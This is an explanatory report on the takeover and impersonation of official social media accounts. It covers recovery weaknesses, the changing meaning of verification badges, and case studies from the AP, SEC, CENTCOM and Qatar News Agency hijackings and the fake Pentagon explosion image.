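# Takeover and Impersonation of Official Accounts in the Age of AI

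## What official accounts are and how control of them is lost

An official account is a social media, messaging or publishing account through which a public body or office-holder speaks in that role. Ministries, armies, police forces, financial regulators, presidents and ambassadors have them, mostly on private companies' platforms, such as X (Twitter until July 2023), Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and Telegram. The office decides what to post, but the company decides nearly everything else, including how people log in, how they regain access after losing a password, and what mark appears beside a name. Attackers have hijacked and imitated official accounts since at least 2013, often by exploiting the parts that the office does not control.

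An official account is valuable to a thief partly because it has an audience, including reporters who may pass its posts on within minutes. It often carries a verification badge, which shows that the platform has checked whose account it is or, on some platforms, only that the holder pays. Readers also presume that the account has authority. They take a post from a defence ministry's account as the ministry's own word, and the account is often where they would check a rumour. Its private messages may hold confidential exchanges, and they let a thief write to people who already trust the office. *A Survey of Social Cybersecurity* (2025) notes that people's trust in any hijacked profile can amplify the harm an attacker does with it.

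### Takeover and impersonation

Account takeover means gaining control of a real account without its owner's permission. Impersonation means posing as a person or organization from an account that is not theirs. An impersonator has to find an audience, and a careful reader may notice an odd username, a recent start date or a small following. After a takeover, these details look right because the account is genuine. The owner has also lost the channel it would normally use to publish a denial, and depends on the platform to recover it.

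Account takeover and impersonation can each lead to the other. Someone who has taken over an account usually goes on to pose as its owner, in public posts or in private messages to the owner's contacts, who may then hand over their own passwords. Attackers also pose as a colleague or the platform's security team to obtain a login, or pose as the owner when they write to the platform. *Achievement Unlocked* (2026), a study of crime against video game players, records at least two cases in which attackers contacted customer support as if they were the victims, got past the verification procedures and changed the account details. Two cases on gaming platforms are too few to show how common this method is, but it doesn't depend on anything specific to games.

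### Four places where control can fail

The people who hold the login are the most obvious target. A press office may have several of them, and any one can fall for phishing, which is tricking someone into giving up a password, code or other access by posing as a trusted party. Two-factor authentication (2FA) asks for a second proof besides the password, such as a code or a security key. It stops an attacker who has only the password, but it does not always stop phishing, because a person who types a password into a fake page may type the code there too. A passkey is a login credential that a device stores and that works only with the genuine site, so nobody can type it into a fake one. *A Catalog of User Authentication Patterns* (2026) rates passkeys as inherently resistant to phishing. The catalogue also says they remove the need for credential recovery, since there is no secret to forget,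 but it lists losing the credential with a lost or broken device as a drawback. Syncing passkeys across devices reduces this risk but makes the owner depend on Apple's or Google's account system, so the owner still needs a way to recover access.

Account recovery usually relies on a phone number or an email address, and an attacker can gain control of either. In a SIM swap, the attacker gets the phone company to move the victim's number to the attacker's SIM card, and then receives the victim's text messages. *A Transcontinental Analysis of Account Remediation Protocols of Popular Websites* (2023) sorts the fallback methods that researchers have studied into email resets, text messages, personal questions and vouching by friends, and cites earlier work that found email resets the most popular. Anyone who controls an inbox can therefore often reset the accounts linked to it. A ministry that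 protects its X login with a security key may still lose the account if reset links go to a former press officer's neglected mailbox and an attacker gets into it.

Outside software is easier to forget. Many press offices use another company's tool to schedule posts or publish to several networks at once. The office authorises the tool once, and the platform then issues it a token, a standing credential that lets the tool post without entering the password again. 2FA on the account does not check each of those posts. Someone who gets into the tool, or into its maker's systems, can therefore post false messages under the office's name without compromising the office's own login.

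Finally, attackers can target the platform's own staff and recovery systems. Somebody at the company must be able to change an account's email address, reset its password or switch off 2FA, because customers who lose a phone would otherwise lose their accounts too. An attacker who deceives or corrupts a person with those powers, or manipulates an automated system that has them, can take an account whose owner made no mistake. Meta's recovery process was the point of failure in the Instagram takeovers of 2026. An office cannot fix weaknesses in the platform's help desk by training its own staff, guarding its phone numbers or removing authorised software it doesn't need.

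### Why recovery is hard

Account recovery is the process by which a platform restores access to someone who says they are locked out. An ordinary login checks what a person presents against something the platform has on file. In recovery, the person cannot present it, so the platform needs other evidence to tell the real owner from a stranger making the same claim. But evidence that an owner can still produce after losing a phone, a password and a mailbox is often evidence that a stranger can find out or fake. Asking for more evidence keeps out more strangers but also shuts out more owners. The platform can reduce both errors only with better evidence, most of which has to exist before the owner loses access.

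Security questions illustrate the problem because they can let attackers in and also lock owners out. They ask for facts the owner is expected to remember, such as the name of a first school. *We've Disabled MFA for You* (2023), a study of how services restore access when someone loses a second login proof, traces criticism of the questions' security back to 2008 and cites a finding that 20% of users had forgotten their own answers after six months. The same study describes earlier work in which researchers could recover only about half of the accounts they had created, and found no settled best practice among the services.

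*Achievement Unlocked* also reports both errors. Some attackers talked support into changing a victim's details, while real victims on the games platform Steam had trouble even reporting a theft, because opening a support ticket typically requires access to the account. That requirement blocks some impostors, but also the owners of stolen accounts.

The most detailed public standard comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) covers people who log in to government information systems, so it does not bind social media companies, but it shows what a careful design involves. NIST recognises four classes of recovery:

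- A saved recovery code, which the owner receives at sign-up and keeps offline. It must contain at least 64 random bits, which gives about 18 billion billion possible values.
- An issued recovery code, which the provider sends to an address on file when the owner asks. Six digits are enough here. That is only a million possibilities, so the provider has to limit the number of guesses, and the real protection is control of the address.
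- A recovery contact, a trusted associate who receives the code on the owner's behalf.
- Repeated identity proofing, in which the owner goes through part of the original identity check again, for example by showing documents.

NIST also permits a method specific to the service, such as dealing with one of the provider's agents, but only if the provider has analysed the risk and documented the method. The provider must notify the owner of every recovery. If the only notification address on file is the one that received the recovery code, the provider must also send a letter by post, because a thief who controls the inbox would otherwise be the only person to read the warning.

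If nobody ever checked the owner's identity, there is no check to repeat. NIST then allows recovery only through the codes and the contact, and an owner who has lost those too has no approved way to regain the account. Some services accept this outcome. IDPro, a professional body for digital identity specialists, describes recovery as part of an "iron triangle" of competing aims and gives the example of the discussion site Reddit, where a user who loses the password, the 2FA devices and the backup codes loses the account permanently.

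That may be tolerable for a hobbyist, but a platform is unlikely to tell a foreign ministry that its account is gone forever. Official accounts will therefore nearly always have some exceptional way to regain access, which is what an impostor wants to find. Researchers are still looking for evidence of identity that is harder to steal. *Indoor Space Authentication by ISS-based Keypoint Extraction from 3D Point Clouds* (2026) proposes that a locked-out user rescan a room registered beforehand, because email and text messages are open to phishing and SIM swaps, and a hardware token may be lost along with the phone. The work is at an early stage and, by the paper's own account, needs substantial further development before real use.

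Recovery time is another difficulty for official accounts. NIST accepts that recovery may involve long waits, which are a sensible safeguard because they give the true owner a chance to object. But while a ministry waits to recover a hijacked account, the hijacker can keep posting to the public in its name.

### What a verification badge means

Platforms introduced badges to deal with impersonation, and official accounts were among the first meant to receive them. In 2009 Tony La Russa, manager of the St. Louis Cardinals baseball team, sued Twitter over an account in his name. Twitter replied in a blog post, *Not Playing Ball* (2009). According to Data & Society's *A Working History of the Verified Internet*, co-founder Biz Stone used the post to dismiss the suit as bordering on frivolous and to announce "verified accounts", marked with a white tick on a blue background. AFP's *Twitter denies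 settling baseball manager's lawsuit* (2009) reported that the trial would start with public officials, public agencies and well-known artists and athletes, and would stay small because checking people took resources.

For thirteen years, the tick on a Twitter account meant that Twitter had confirmed who was behind it. Many people also read it as an honour. Twitter stopped accepting new accounts for verification in 2017, after an outcry over its verification of Jason Kessler, an organiser of the white supremacist rally in Charlottesville. Fortune (2021) reported that the programme returned in May 2021 for government officials, companies, journalists and other prominent users.

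The tick's meaning changed after Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. On 9 November Twitter began to sell the tick for $7.99 a month. According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), accounts with the new tick posed as Donald Trump, the basketball player LeBron James and the drug company Eli Lilly, among others, and Twitter suspended sales after two days. Sales resumed on 12 December, for accounts at least 90 days old with a confirmed phone number. Musk had meanwhile announced separate marks, gold for companies and grey for governments. In April 2023 the company began to remove the old ticks from holders who did not pay. A year later Fortune (2024) reported that X would give the tick free to accounts with more than 2,500 paying subscribers among their followers, so the tick no longer reliably showed even that the holder had paid.

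*Renting credibility* (Samyn and Rossetti, 2026), an article for the European consumer organisation BEUC, criticises X for changing what the blue tick meant while keeping its appearance. The European Commission reached the same view under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It estimated from X's staffing figures that reviewers spent an average of at most 53 to 79 seconds on each application. It also relied on a survey in which more than half of respondents wrongly thought that the blue tick still required proof of identity. X disputed how much weight the survey deserved and argued that users generally knew about the change. The survey dates from 2023, when paid ticks were new, so the share of people who misread them may have fallen since. Even a much smaller share would matter in an emergency. Paying accounts also get priority in the replies under other people's posts,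 which is useful to an impostor.

The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for the blue tick and two unrelated breaches. The breach involving the tick was its misleading design; the law does not require platforms to verify anyone, as the Polish regulator noted in UKE's *European Commission imposes first fine under the DSA* (2025). Verfassungsblog (2025), a forum for constitutional law, published a sharp criticism of the decision as an attempt to assert authority. X is appealing. In the meantime, it has kept the tick but calls its holders in the European Economic Area "Premium" users instead of "verified" ones. The plan that the Commission accepted in July 2026 covers advertising records and researchers' access to data, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), and does not change the tick.

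In mid-2026, a blue tick on X meant that an account had an active subscription and had passed a few basic checks. A separate identity check was optional. Meta also charges for the very similar blue tick on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, but grants it only after confirming the subscriber's identity. People who use both companies' apps have to remember this difference.

X's *About grey checkmark* reserves the grey mark for government bodies, from national ministries and embassies down to local agencies, and for a list of senior people that includes heads of state, cabinet members, legislators, ambassadors and governors, but not mayors. Applicants upload identity documents or link a government email address, which X can compare with a later claim to the account. Officials lose the mark when they leave office, and organisations lose it when a government disbands or reorganises them. X checks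 identity when it grants the mark, so the mark identifies the account's owner but does not show whether someone has since hijacked the account.

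## False posts that moved markets: the Associated Press in 2013 and the SEC in 2024

Most of the harm from a hijacked account is hard to measure, but exchanges record prices from second to second, so anyone can look up how far a price moved after a false post and how long it took to return. The two best-known cases are the hijackings of accounts belonging to the Associated Press (AP), the American news agency, in April 2013 and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities markets regulator, in January 2024. The AP is not a public body, but newsrooms and traders treated its Twitter account as an authority much as they would a public body's.

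### The White House tweet

At 1:07 p.m. Washington time on Tuesday 23 April 2013, someone with access to the AP's Twitter account posted a false report, which KQED reproduced: "Breaking: Two explosions in the White House and Barack Obama is injured." The attackers also got into a second AP account, AP Mobile. According to MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013), phishing attempts on the AP's corporate network preceded the hack. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the attackers got the password through phishing.

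At 1:12 p.m., the AP announced that its account had been hacked and that the report was false. The White House press secretary, Jay Carney, told reporters that the president was fine. Twitter suspended the account after 15 minutes and about 4,000 retweets, according to ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013). *Opinion Dynamics and Price Formation* (2014), a paper on how traders influence one another, reports that the first 4,000 retweets took less than a minute. If so, Twitter suspended the account long after the tweet had reached most of the people who would act on it.

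The Syrian Electronic Army, a hacking group that supported President Bashar al-Assad in Syria's civil war, claimed responsibility the same day. According to a Reuters story in the Daily Maverick, the group had earlier taken credit for breaking into the Twitter accounts of National Public Radio, the BBC, the CBS programme *60 Minutes* and Reuters. *Opinion Dynamics and Price Formation* calls it an open question whether the group meant to push down share prices.

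Share prices fell almost at once. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, stood at about 14,697 before the tweet. It began to drop at 1:08, levelled off near 14,549 at 1:10 and was back at 14,690 by 1:13, according to the Washington Post's *Syrian hackers claim AP hack that tipped stock market by $136 billion*. A trader's blog post, *Twitter caused the Stock Market to Crash! (not really)*, puts the start of the selling a minute later but also reports that prices had recovered within six minutes of the tweet. The Associated Press (2013) reported that oil also fell and then rose again, and that the yield on ten-year US government debt briefly dropped as traders shifted money into safer investments.

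The Dow stopped falling about two minutes before the AP issued its written statement, when word was already spreading that the tweet was wrong. The AP's Washington staff and media relations team were among those who disclosed the breach in the first ten minutes, and reporters at the White House could see that nothing had exploded. The AP was one of several parties able to correct the record, which helps explain why the episode was so short.

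Reuters estimated that the fall had briefly wiped $136.5 billion off the value of the S&P 500, a broader index of large US companies. International Business Times explained that this was based on a 0.93% fall in the index, whose companies were together worth about $14.6 trillion. Other estimates were lower, such as the $121 billion in WatersTechnology's *Post 'Hash Crash,' Social Media Traders Experience Trust Issues*. All of these estimates apply the lowest price of the dip to every share in the index, including the great majority that nobody sold. Shareholders who did not trade had lost almost nothing by 1:13. People who sold near the bottom did lose money, and their buyers gained. Those losses must have been a small fraction of $136.5 billion, since few of the shares can have changed hands in three minutes.

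### What the fall shows about automated trading

Many traders concluded that computer programs had read the tweet. Some firms run programs that scan news feeds and social media for particular words and place orders without human approval. In *Hoax Shows Growth in Algorithmic Trading*, in the Wall Street Journal, Rogow (2013) reported that such a program had set off the selling by reacting to combinations like "explosion" and "White House" from sources it treated as legitimate. Programmers and traders told Rogow that the firm running the program could have been fairly small. Two weeks after the event, regulators had not identified the firm.

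A small firm could hardly have pushed down the whole market alone, so most explanations add a further step. A commentary reposted on the traders' forum MQL5 suggested that a handful of algorithms sold first and that high-frequency trading firms then pulled out. These firms use computers to buy and sell within fractions of a second, and their standing offers normally make it easy for others to trade. When they withdraw, sellers have to accept lower offers and prices fall faster. The commentary compared this to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and rebounded within minutes. Its author called this explanation the consensus but added that it would take months to know exactly what had happened, so it is better read as an informed guess made within days of the event.

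*Opinion Dynamics and Price Formation* also concludes that one tweet cannot account for the fall, and points to traders' reactions to one another and the growth of high-frequency trading. It says investors of every kind trusted the tweet without checking because the AP had a reputation for reliability and its account carried Twitter's check mark. The paper uses the AP case to motivate a mathematical model of how opinions spread through a network of traders. Such a model can show that a small shock can grow into a market-wide fall, but not which orders came from machines on 23 April.

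The fall began one or two minutes after the tweet, which complicates the simplest explanation, because a program that trades on keywords can act in well under a second. The programs may have been set to require a burst of retweets or a second source before selling. Or people may have sold first, with programs then responding to the falling price without processing any news. Distinguishing these possibilities would require records of individual orders, matched to the firms that placed them, because minute-by-minute price charts aren't detailed enough.

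Automation may also have shortened the dip. Some traders told Reuters that automatic trading explained the bounce as well as the fall, which is plausible if programs buy when prices drop below their usual range or when they detect the word "hacked". *The Rise of Social Bots* (2014) stressed the danger of automatic trading systems, which had no means of checking facts. It described another episode in which trading algorithms picked up an orchestrated online conversation about one company and traded heavily in its shares. Investors had lost money by the time analysts noticed and trading stopped. Language models can now judge the source and plausibility of a report much better than a keyword search can, but trading firms may not give them time to do so, since the first to act on true news earns the most.

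### The SEC's Bitcoin announcement

In early January 2024, traders were waiting for the SEC to decide whether to allow spot Bitcoin exchange-traded funds (ETFs). These funds hold Bitcoin, and their shares trade on a stock exchange, so people can invest in the cryptocurrency through an ordinary brokerage account. At 4:11 p.m. on Tuesday 9 January, a post on the SEC's X account falsely announced that the Commission had approved them.

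According to the SEC's chronology (2024), the intruder posted again about two minutes after the false announcement, writing only "$BTC", the ticker symbol for Bitcoin, and later deleted that post. The intruder also liked two posts by other accounts. At 4:26 the SEC's press staff used the official account of its chair, Gary Gensler, to warn the public that someone had compromised the agency's account and that it had approved nothing. They then deleted the false announcement and at 4:42 posted a correction on the SEC's account. The staff believe that the intruder lost access between 4:40 and 5:30, so the agency and the intruder may both have been able to post from the account for most of an hour.

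Bitcoin rose from about $46,730 to just under $48,000 after the false post and fell to around $45,200 after the denial, according to Fortune (2025). That is a rise of about 2.7% followed by a drop of nearly 6%. Anyone who bought at the top and sold at the bottom lost about $2,800 per Bitcoin. The price ended up lower than it had been before the false post, which suggests that traders had not simply gone back to what they knew at 4:10. Some may have taken the denial as a sign that the SEC would refuse the funds, or may have had to sell because they had bought with borrowed money, though neither explanation is established.

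The SEC did approve the funds the next day. Many traders had already expected approval, which probably made the false post easier to believe. That expectation probably also limited the rise, because the price before the post already reflected a good chance of approval.

The SEC announces its decisions on its website and uses social media only to amplify those announcements, as Gensler explained three days later. A careful trader could have checked the site and found no approval, but enough people bought without checking to move the price. Making the website the authoritative source therefore gave the market little protection.

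### The phone number and the missing 2FA

Two days after the takeover, the SEC and its phone company determined that someone had used a SIM swap to take control of the phone number linked to the account, which allowed them to reset the account's password. The SEC found no evidence that the attacker had entered its systems, devices or other social media accounts.

The account had no 2FA when it was hijacked. In July 2023 SEC staff had trouble getting into the account and asked X's support team to switch 2FA off. They regained access, but nobody switched 2FA back on until after the hijacking six months later. Axios' *SEC says "SIM swap" attack behind recent social media hack* (2024) noted that the request came after X had made 2FA by text message a paid feature. The SEC itself mentioned only "issues accessing the account".

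SC Media wrote that 2FA would likely have prevented the hack, but that depends on the kind of 2FA. If the SEC had gone back to codes by text message, X would have sent them to the phone number the attackers controlled, and the Justice Department describes defeating such codes as the purpose of SIM-swapping groups. A security key or an app that generates codes on the owner's device would have been a much greater obstacle. The July 2023 lapse was serious, but it mattered so much because a phone number alone was enough to reset the SEC account's password.

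The failure was embarrassing for an agency that expects good security of others. In October 2023, Gensler had reminded people on X to secure their financial accounts and recommended multi-factor authentication (Insurance Journal, 2024). By then, the SEC's own account had been without it for about three months. Senators Wyden and Lummis asked the agency's inspector general to investigate, citing the "obvious potential for market manipulation".

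The inspector general's office investigated jointly with the FBI. In its public summary, part of *The Inspector General's Statement on the SEC's Management and Performance Challenges*, the SEC Office of Inspector General (2024) put the rise in Bitcoin at $1,000, or 2.5%. Relying on X's security team, it found that the SEC had not protected the account with 2FA, which had let the hacker in through the SIM swap. In the same chapter, the office wrote that the agency's technology staff and contractors had "sometimes taken actions without anticipating their downstream effects". Though general, the remark fits the decision to remove a safeguard to solve a login problem. The office also reported that weaknesses still kept the SEC's wider information security programme from earning an "effective" rating.

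### The prosecution of Eric Council Jr.

The FBI arrested Eric Council Jr., of Alabama, in October 2024, and he pleaded guilty in February 2025 to conspiracy to commit aggravated identity theft and access device fraud. He had carried out the SIM swap. According to the Department of Justice's *Guilty Plea in Hacking of the SEC's X Account*, another member of the group had already identified the person authorised to use the phone number. Council used a forged identity document to pose as that person to the phone company, received the reset code for the X account and passed it on. Someone else then logged in and published the false announcement.

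In May 2025 Judge Amy Berman Jackson sentenced Council to 14 months in prison and three years of supervised release, and ordered him to forfeit $50,000. Prosecutors had asked for two years, according to *Cybersecurity* (2025), a post on a website for corporate lawyers. The $50,000 matches what Council admitted to receiving for SIM swaps over about six months, so the group paid him at most that much for his part in the SEC takeover. The Department of Justice's *Alabama Man Sentenced to 14 Months* records that his co-conspirators paid him in Bitcoin.

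Council had not been especially careful. The Department of Justice's *Alabama Man Sentenced in Hack of SEC X Account* lists searches that agents found on his laptop, including "what are some signs that the FBI is after you". He also admitted trying to carry out more SIM swaps in June 2024, five months after the SEC takeover. Prosecutors said the conspiracy aimed to manipulate the value of Bitcoin, but their announcements do not include a figure for what anyone earned by trading on the false post. The public record shows that the scheme moved the price, but not whether it was profitable.

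### The Pentagon image of May 2023

Neither takeover depended on AI. A false report that spread between the two probably did involve AI, but nobody hijacked an account. On the morning of 22 May 2023, Twitter users shared a picture of black smoke beside a large building and claimed there had been an explosion near the Pentagon, the headquarters of the US Department of Defense. There had been no explosion, and PolitiFact pointed out that the building in the picture was not the Pentagon. Most outlets described the image as AI-generated, often adding "apparently", as Michigan Public (2023) did.

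The picture seemed credible because of the accounts that shared it. One had a paid badge and looked at first glance like a news feed from Bloomberg, the financial news company, as a journalist quoted by The New Arab complained. A stranger could not have bought that badge before November 2022, when Twitter began selling it. West Hawaii Today (2023) reported that investment websites popular with day traders also repeated the claim, as did a Russian state news agency in a tweet it later deleted.

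Science Times (2023) reports that two of the early tweets were posted at 10:09 a.m. Just before 10:30, the fire department of Arlington, Virginia, where the Pentagon is located, posted a joint statement with the Pentagon's police saying there had been no explosion. According to Snopes, the fire department's profile carried the label for government bodies, so readers had some way to tell it from the imitation news feed.

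West Hawaii Today reported a "modest" 0.3% drop in the S&P 500, while gold and US government bonds briefly rose. Snopes relayed a similar figure, 0.26% within four minutes of one prominent tweet, and said only that the fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon "may have" caused the drop. PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Image of Pentagon Explosion Caused Markets to Dip* (2023) reproduced a market newsletter's tweet claiming a 30-point fall and a $500 billion swing. That claim is doubtful, because with the index at roughly 4,200, a 30-point fall would have been about 0.7%, more than twice what the other reports give.

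### Comparing the price moves

The table compares the three cases. Correction time is the time between a false official message and a public denial that reaches the same audience. The Pentagon image did not come from an official account, so its correction time runs from the early tweets to the fire department's post.

| | AP, 2013 | Pentagon image, 2023 | SEC, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the post appeared | Hijacked account of a news agency | Ordinary accounts, at least one with a paid badge | Hijacked account of a regulator |
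| Market | S&P 500 | S&P 500 | Bitcoin |
| First move | Down 0.93% within about 3 minutes | Down about 0.3% within about 5 minutes | Up about 2.7% |
| Correction time | 5 minutes | About 20 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Afterwards | Back near its old level about 6 minutes after the tweet | Recovered after a brief dip | Down nearly 6% from the peak |

The same index fell about three times as far after one line of text from the AP's real account as after an alarming fake picture from accounts without official standing, even though the AP denied its tweet four times as fast. Control of a trusted account may well matter more than a convincing fake image, but these cases are weak evidence for that. An injured president is bigger news than smoke near the Pentagon, and trading firms had had ten years to learn from the AP hoax by the time the picture appeared. The 2023 dip was also small enough to have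 been partly chance, since an index can move by 0.3% on a quiet morning for no obvious reason. The AP fall is much easier to attribute, because shares, oil and bond yields all moved sharply within minutes of the tweet and then recovered.

The SEC figures are even harder to compare with the others. Bitcoin often moves by several per cent in a day, so a 2.7% change means less there than it would in the S&P 500. The false news was also good and largely expected. All three cases are famous because prices moved. Hijackers have posted plenty of false messages that no trader noticed, so an average over the well-known cases would overstate the effect of a typical false post.

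Broader research offers some evidence that the source matters. *Investigating Online Financial Misinformation and Its Consequences* (2023), a survey of the field, describes a study that compared fake financial news with legitimate articles. Fake news raised trading volume, but by less than real news did, and share prices reacted less to it. Investors generally seem to discount reports that look doubtful. They have much less reason to doubt a post from a genuine official account, so the discount is probably smaller there, though the study did not test hijacked accounts.

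Prices do not always recover as fast as they did in 2013. In 2008 a false report that the parent company of United Airlines had gone bankrupt cut its share price by 76% within minutes. The shares closed 11% below the previous day's price, and the effect lasted for more than six days, according to research cited in *Modeling the spread of fake news on Twitter* (2020). One reason may be that the 2013 claim was easier to check. Reporters inside the White House could see at once that it was false, but investors in 2008 had no quick way to confirm that the airline could pay its debts.

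## Hijacked military and state news channels: US Central Command, Qatar and Poland

Market prices don't measure the effect of politically motivated hijackings, which is visible mainly in how newspapers, governments and the public responded. In 2015 attackers took over the social media accounts of US Central Command, and in 2017 attackers planted a false story on the Qatar News Agency. Between 2020 and 2024 others attacked Polish politicians and the Polish Press Agency. The attackers used written text, photographs, and existing videos and documents. None of them needed generative AI, so these cases provide a baseline for judging what AI has changed since. The victims disowned the false messages, but some denials worked much better than others.

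### US Central Command, January 2015

US Central Command (CENTCOM) oversees American military action in 20 countries from Egypt to Pakistan. In January 2015 its forces were bombing the jihadist group Islamic State (ISIS), and it publicised the air strikes on Twitter and YouTube. At 12:29 p.m. Washington time on 12 January, a message appeared on its Twitter account: "AMERICAN SOLDIERS, WE ARE COMING, WATCH YOUR BACK. ISIS."

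The hijackers of US Central Command's accounts called themselves CyberCaliphate. Good, Cohan and Ferran (2015) reported in *'Cybervandalism': ISIS Supporters Hijack US Military Social Media Accounts* that the group replaced the command's logo with the words "i love you isis". It then posted what it claimed were contact details for dozens of personnel, and then a stream of official-looking documents. On YouTube, the hijackers put ISIS propaganda alongside the command's footage of air strikes on ISIS.

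U.S. Central Command (2015) said the compromise lasted about 30 minutes, while The New Republic reported that it lasted more than 40 minutes before Twitter suspended the account. Thompson (2015), in *Twitter Hacking Gives Pentagon a Black Eye*, said Twitter suspended the account shortly after 1 p.m., which is consistent with either figure. CENTCOM issued a statement at about 5 p.m. and was tweeting again at 7:07 p.m., according to Data Center Knowledge's *US Military Social Media Accounts Hacked by ISIS Sympathizers Cyber Caliphate*.

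CENTCOM initially assessed that the hijackers had posted no classified information, and that nothing they posted came from its server or its social media accounts. Officials told NBC News, according to Common Dreams (2015), that the contact details were for "official use only", a restriction short of classification. They added that the slides about China and North Korea were not military documents, and that some came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

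The next day the head of the command, General Lloyd Austin, gave a slightly different account. He wrote in U.S. Central Command's *Gen. Austin sends letter to servicemembers, families following cyber vandalism incident* (2015) that the hijackers had tweeted "information obtained from the accounts". He may have learned more overnight or worded his letter imprecisely. If he was right, the hijackers did take information, though he too said that none of it was classified.

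The hijackers announced themselves, so readers were unlikely to mistake the posts for CENTCOM's own words. But CENTCOM had to deny the implication that ISIS had broken into military computers. Reporters supported the denial by finding some of the "leaked" documents on public Pentagon websites. RAND's *Decoding the Breach* (2015), by David Gompert and Martin Libicki, pointed out that one of the documents was a Wikipedia article.

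Gompert and Libicki nevertheless wrote that many people had come away believing that terrorists had commandeered the command's computer system. They saw no operational harm but called the hijacking a propaganda coup because it could impress potential recruits, if not computer experts. This was their judgement, and they cited no evidence that anyone joined ISIS because of the hijacking. The threats also frightened service members' families, and no factual correction could undo that harm. Austin wrote his letter because of their fear.

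CENTCOM did not explain in either statement how the hijackers got in. The New Republic noted that the command did not appear to have set up 2FA on Twitter. Fox News reported that the Pentagon ordered new, stronger passwords for 50 social media sites run by the Office of the Secretary of Defense. However, stronger passwords do not stop phishing.

### Who was CyberCaliphate?

Most early reports described the hijackers as ISIS supporters. According to a Reuters report relayed by International Business Times, US and European investigators believed the group's leader was Junaid Hussain, a 20-year-old British hacker who had moved to Syria, but it was unclear whether he had carried out this attack. In Motherboard's *Alleged ISIS fighter denies link to the CENTCOM hack*, a person using an account attributed to Hussain denied any connection. Thompson reported another reason for doubt, that ISIS did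 not call itself "ISIS".

Later evidence pointed to Russia. In February 2015, five American military wives whom CNN had quoted in a story about the CENTCOM hijacking received death threats in CyberCaliphate's name. Three years later, an Associated Press investigation, *Russian Threatened American Military Wives By Posing As IS Hackers*, linked the threats to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments identify with Russian military intelligence. Using a list of 4,700 Gmail addresses that APT28 had targeted, the reporters found that the group had tried to break into the women's mailboxes at about the time of the threats. French officials also saw signs of APT28 in an April 2015 attack on the broadcaster TV5 Monde, in which the attackers displayed CyberCaliphate's logo.

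In October 2018 the British government listed "CyberCaliphate" among the names associated with the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. But the government's *UK exposes Russian cyber attacks* does not include the CENTCOM hijacking among the attacks it attributes to the GRU. The Associated Press evidence also concerns events after the hijacking, and hackers often borrow one another's names. It is plausible that Russian operatives posing as jihadists hijacked the accounts, but the public evidence doesn't establish it.

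### The false speech by the emir of Qatar

At 12:13 a.m. on 24 May 2017, attackers posted a report on the website of the government-run Qatar News Agency (QNA) without announcing themselves. It described a speech that the emir, Sheikh Tamim bin Hamad al-Thani, had supposedly given at a military graduation ceremony. The timing made the report inflammatory because three days earlier, at a summit in Riyadh, Arab leaders had joined US President Donald Trump in presenting Iran as the main source of the region's problems.

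MEMRI's *Uproar In The Gulf Following Alleged Statements By Qatari Emir* (2017) translates the remarks at length. The emir supposedly called it "unwise" to escalate the conflict with Iran, described Hamas as the legitimate representative of the Palestinian people and defended Hezbollah. He supposedly accused Egypt, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain of campaigning against Qatar, and said relations with the Trump administration were strained. The remarks also went out on QNA's social media accounts and, according to Mother Jones' *WaPo* (2017), on the ticker of Qatari state television's nightly news.

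QNA removed the report after about half an hour. The Qatari Government Communications Office's *Statement by GCO Director in response to NBC News* says the government alerted broadcasters and other media across the region within 45 minutes. That was slower than the SEC's correction in 2024, but reasonably quick for the middle of the night. It made little difference, as media in some neighbouring states kept reporting the remarks, Reuters (2017) noted later that day. The Saudi newspaper *Al-Jazirah* accused the emir on its front page of stabbing his neighbours with an "Iranian dagger".

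The denial was less convincing because the remarks were believable and broadly in line with Qatar's known positions. Al-Bab's *Qatar's hacking claim* (2017), an analysis on a website about Arab politics, suggested that they could easily reflect what the emir said in private. Some people therefore saw the hacking story as an excuse for an embarrassing outburst. The false report had also spread to other Qatari channels, which made it look as if several sources had confirmed it.

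The Saudi-owned channel Al-Arabiya argued that no hack had taken place. It cited a Qatari television clip about the ceremony and the posts on QNA's social media accounts, which it said would be difficult to hack at the same time as the website. Al-Bab answered that the clip showed the emir at the ceremony but not speaking, while a voiceover and subtitles repeated QNA's report. The social media posts could have come from QNA employees routinely sharing whatever appeared on the website. One intrusion could therefore have led to both the clip and the posts.

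Al-Bab also criticised Qatar for offering no proof. The government had said only that "an unknown entity" had hacked the site, which would not persuade a sceptic. Ahmad al-Jarallah, the editor of a Kuwaiti newspaper, wanted the denial to come from the top of the Qatari government, not from an anonymous official. His complaint weakens the Government Communications Office's claim that media accepted the correction promptly everywhere except in Saudi Arabia and the UAE.

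Qatar's *Ministry of the Interior Statement on Piracy Crime* (2017) reported that intruders had installed a file on the Qatar News Agency's system in April. The statement is dated 7 June, by which time Qatar's neighbours had already cut ties with the country.

No audio or video of the speech had come to light, which helped Qatar's case from the start. A convincing recording would have been hard to forge in 2017. Voice cloning, which generates speech that sounds like a particular person, has since made that much easier.

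### Who hacked the Qatar News Agency?

On 6 June CNN reported that US investigators believed Russian hackers had planted the story, according to Snopes (2017). In July, however, the Washington Post quoted unnamed US intelligence officials who blamed the UAE. According to Associated Press' *UAE behind hacking of Qatari media*, the officials said senior members of the Emirati government had discussed the plan on 23 May, the day before the false report appeared. Al-Bab's *Hacking of Qatar website was 'planned in advance'* (2017) noted that the officials did not know whether the UAE had carried out the hack itself or paid someone else to do it. Both reports could be true if the UAE hired Russian hackers, but neither establishes that.

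UAE minister Anwar Gargash told an audience in London that the Post's story was untrue, according to DW's *UAE denies Qatar media hack* (2017).

Qatar's investigators, helped by the FBI, dated the first intrusion to 19 April. If so, the operation began before the Emirati discussion of 23 May, though that discussion could have been about how to use access that someone already had. Gulf Times reported that Qatar's attorney general later said the hackers had worked through iPhones with internet addresses in countries blockading Qatar, which can show where the connections came from but not who ordered the operation.

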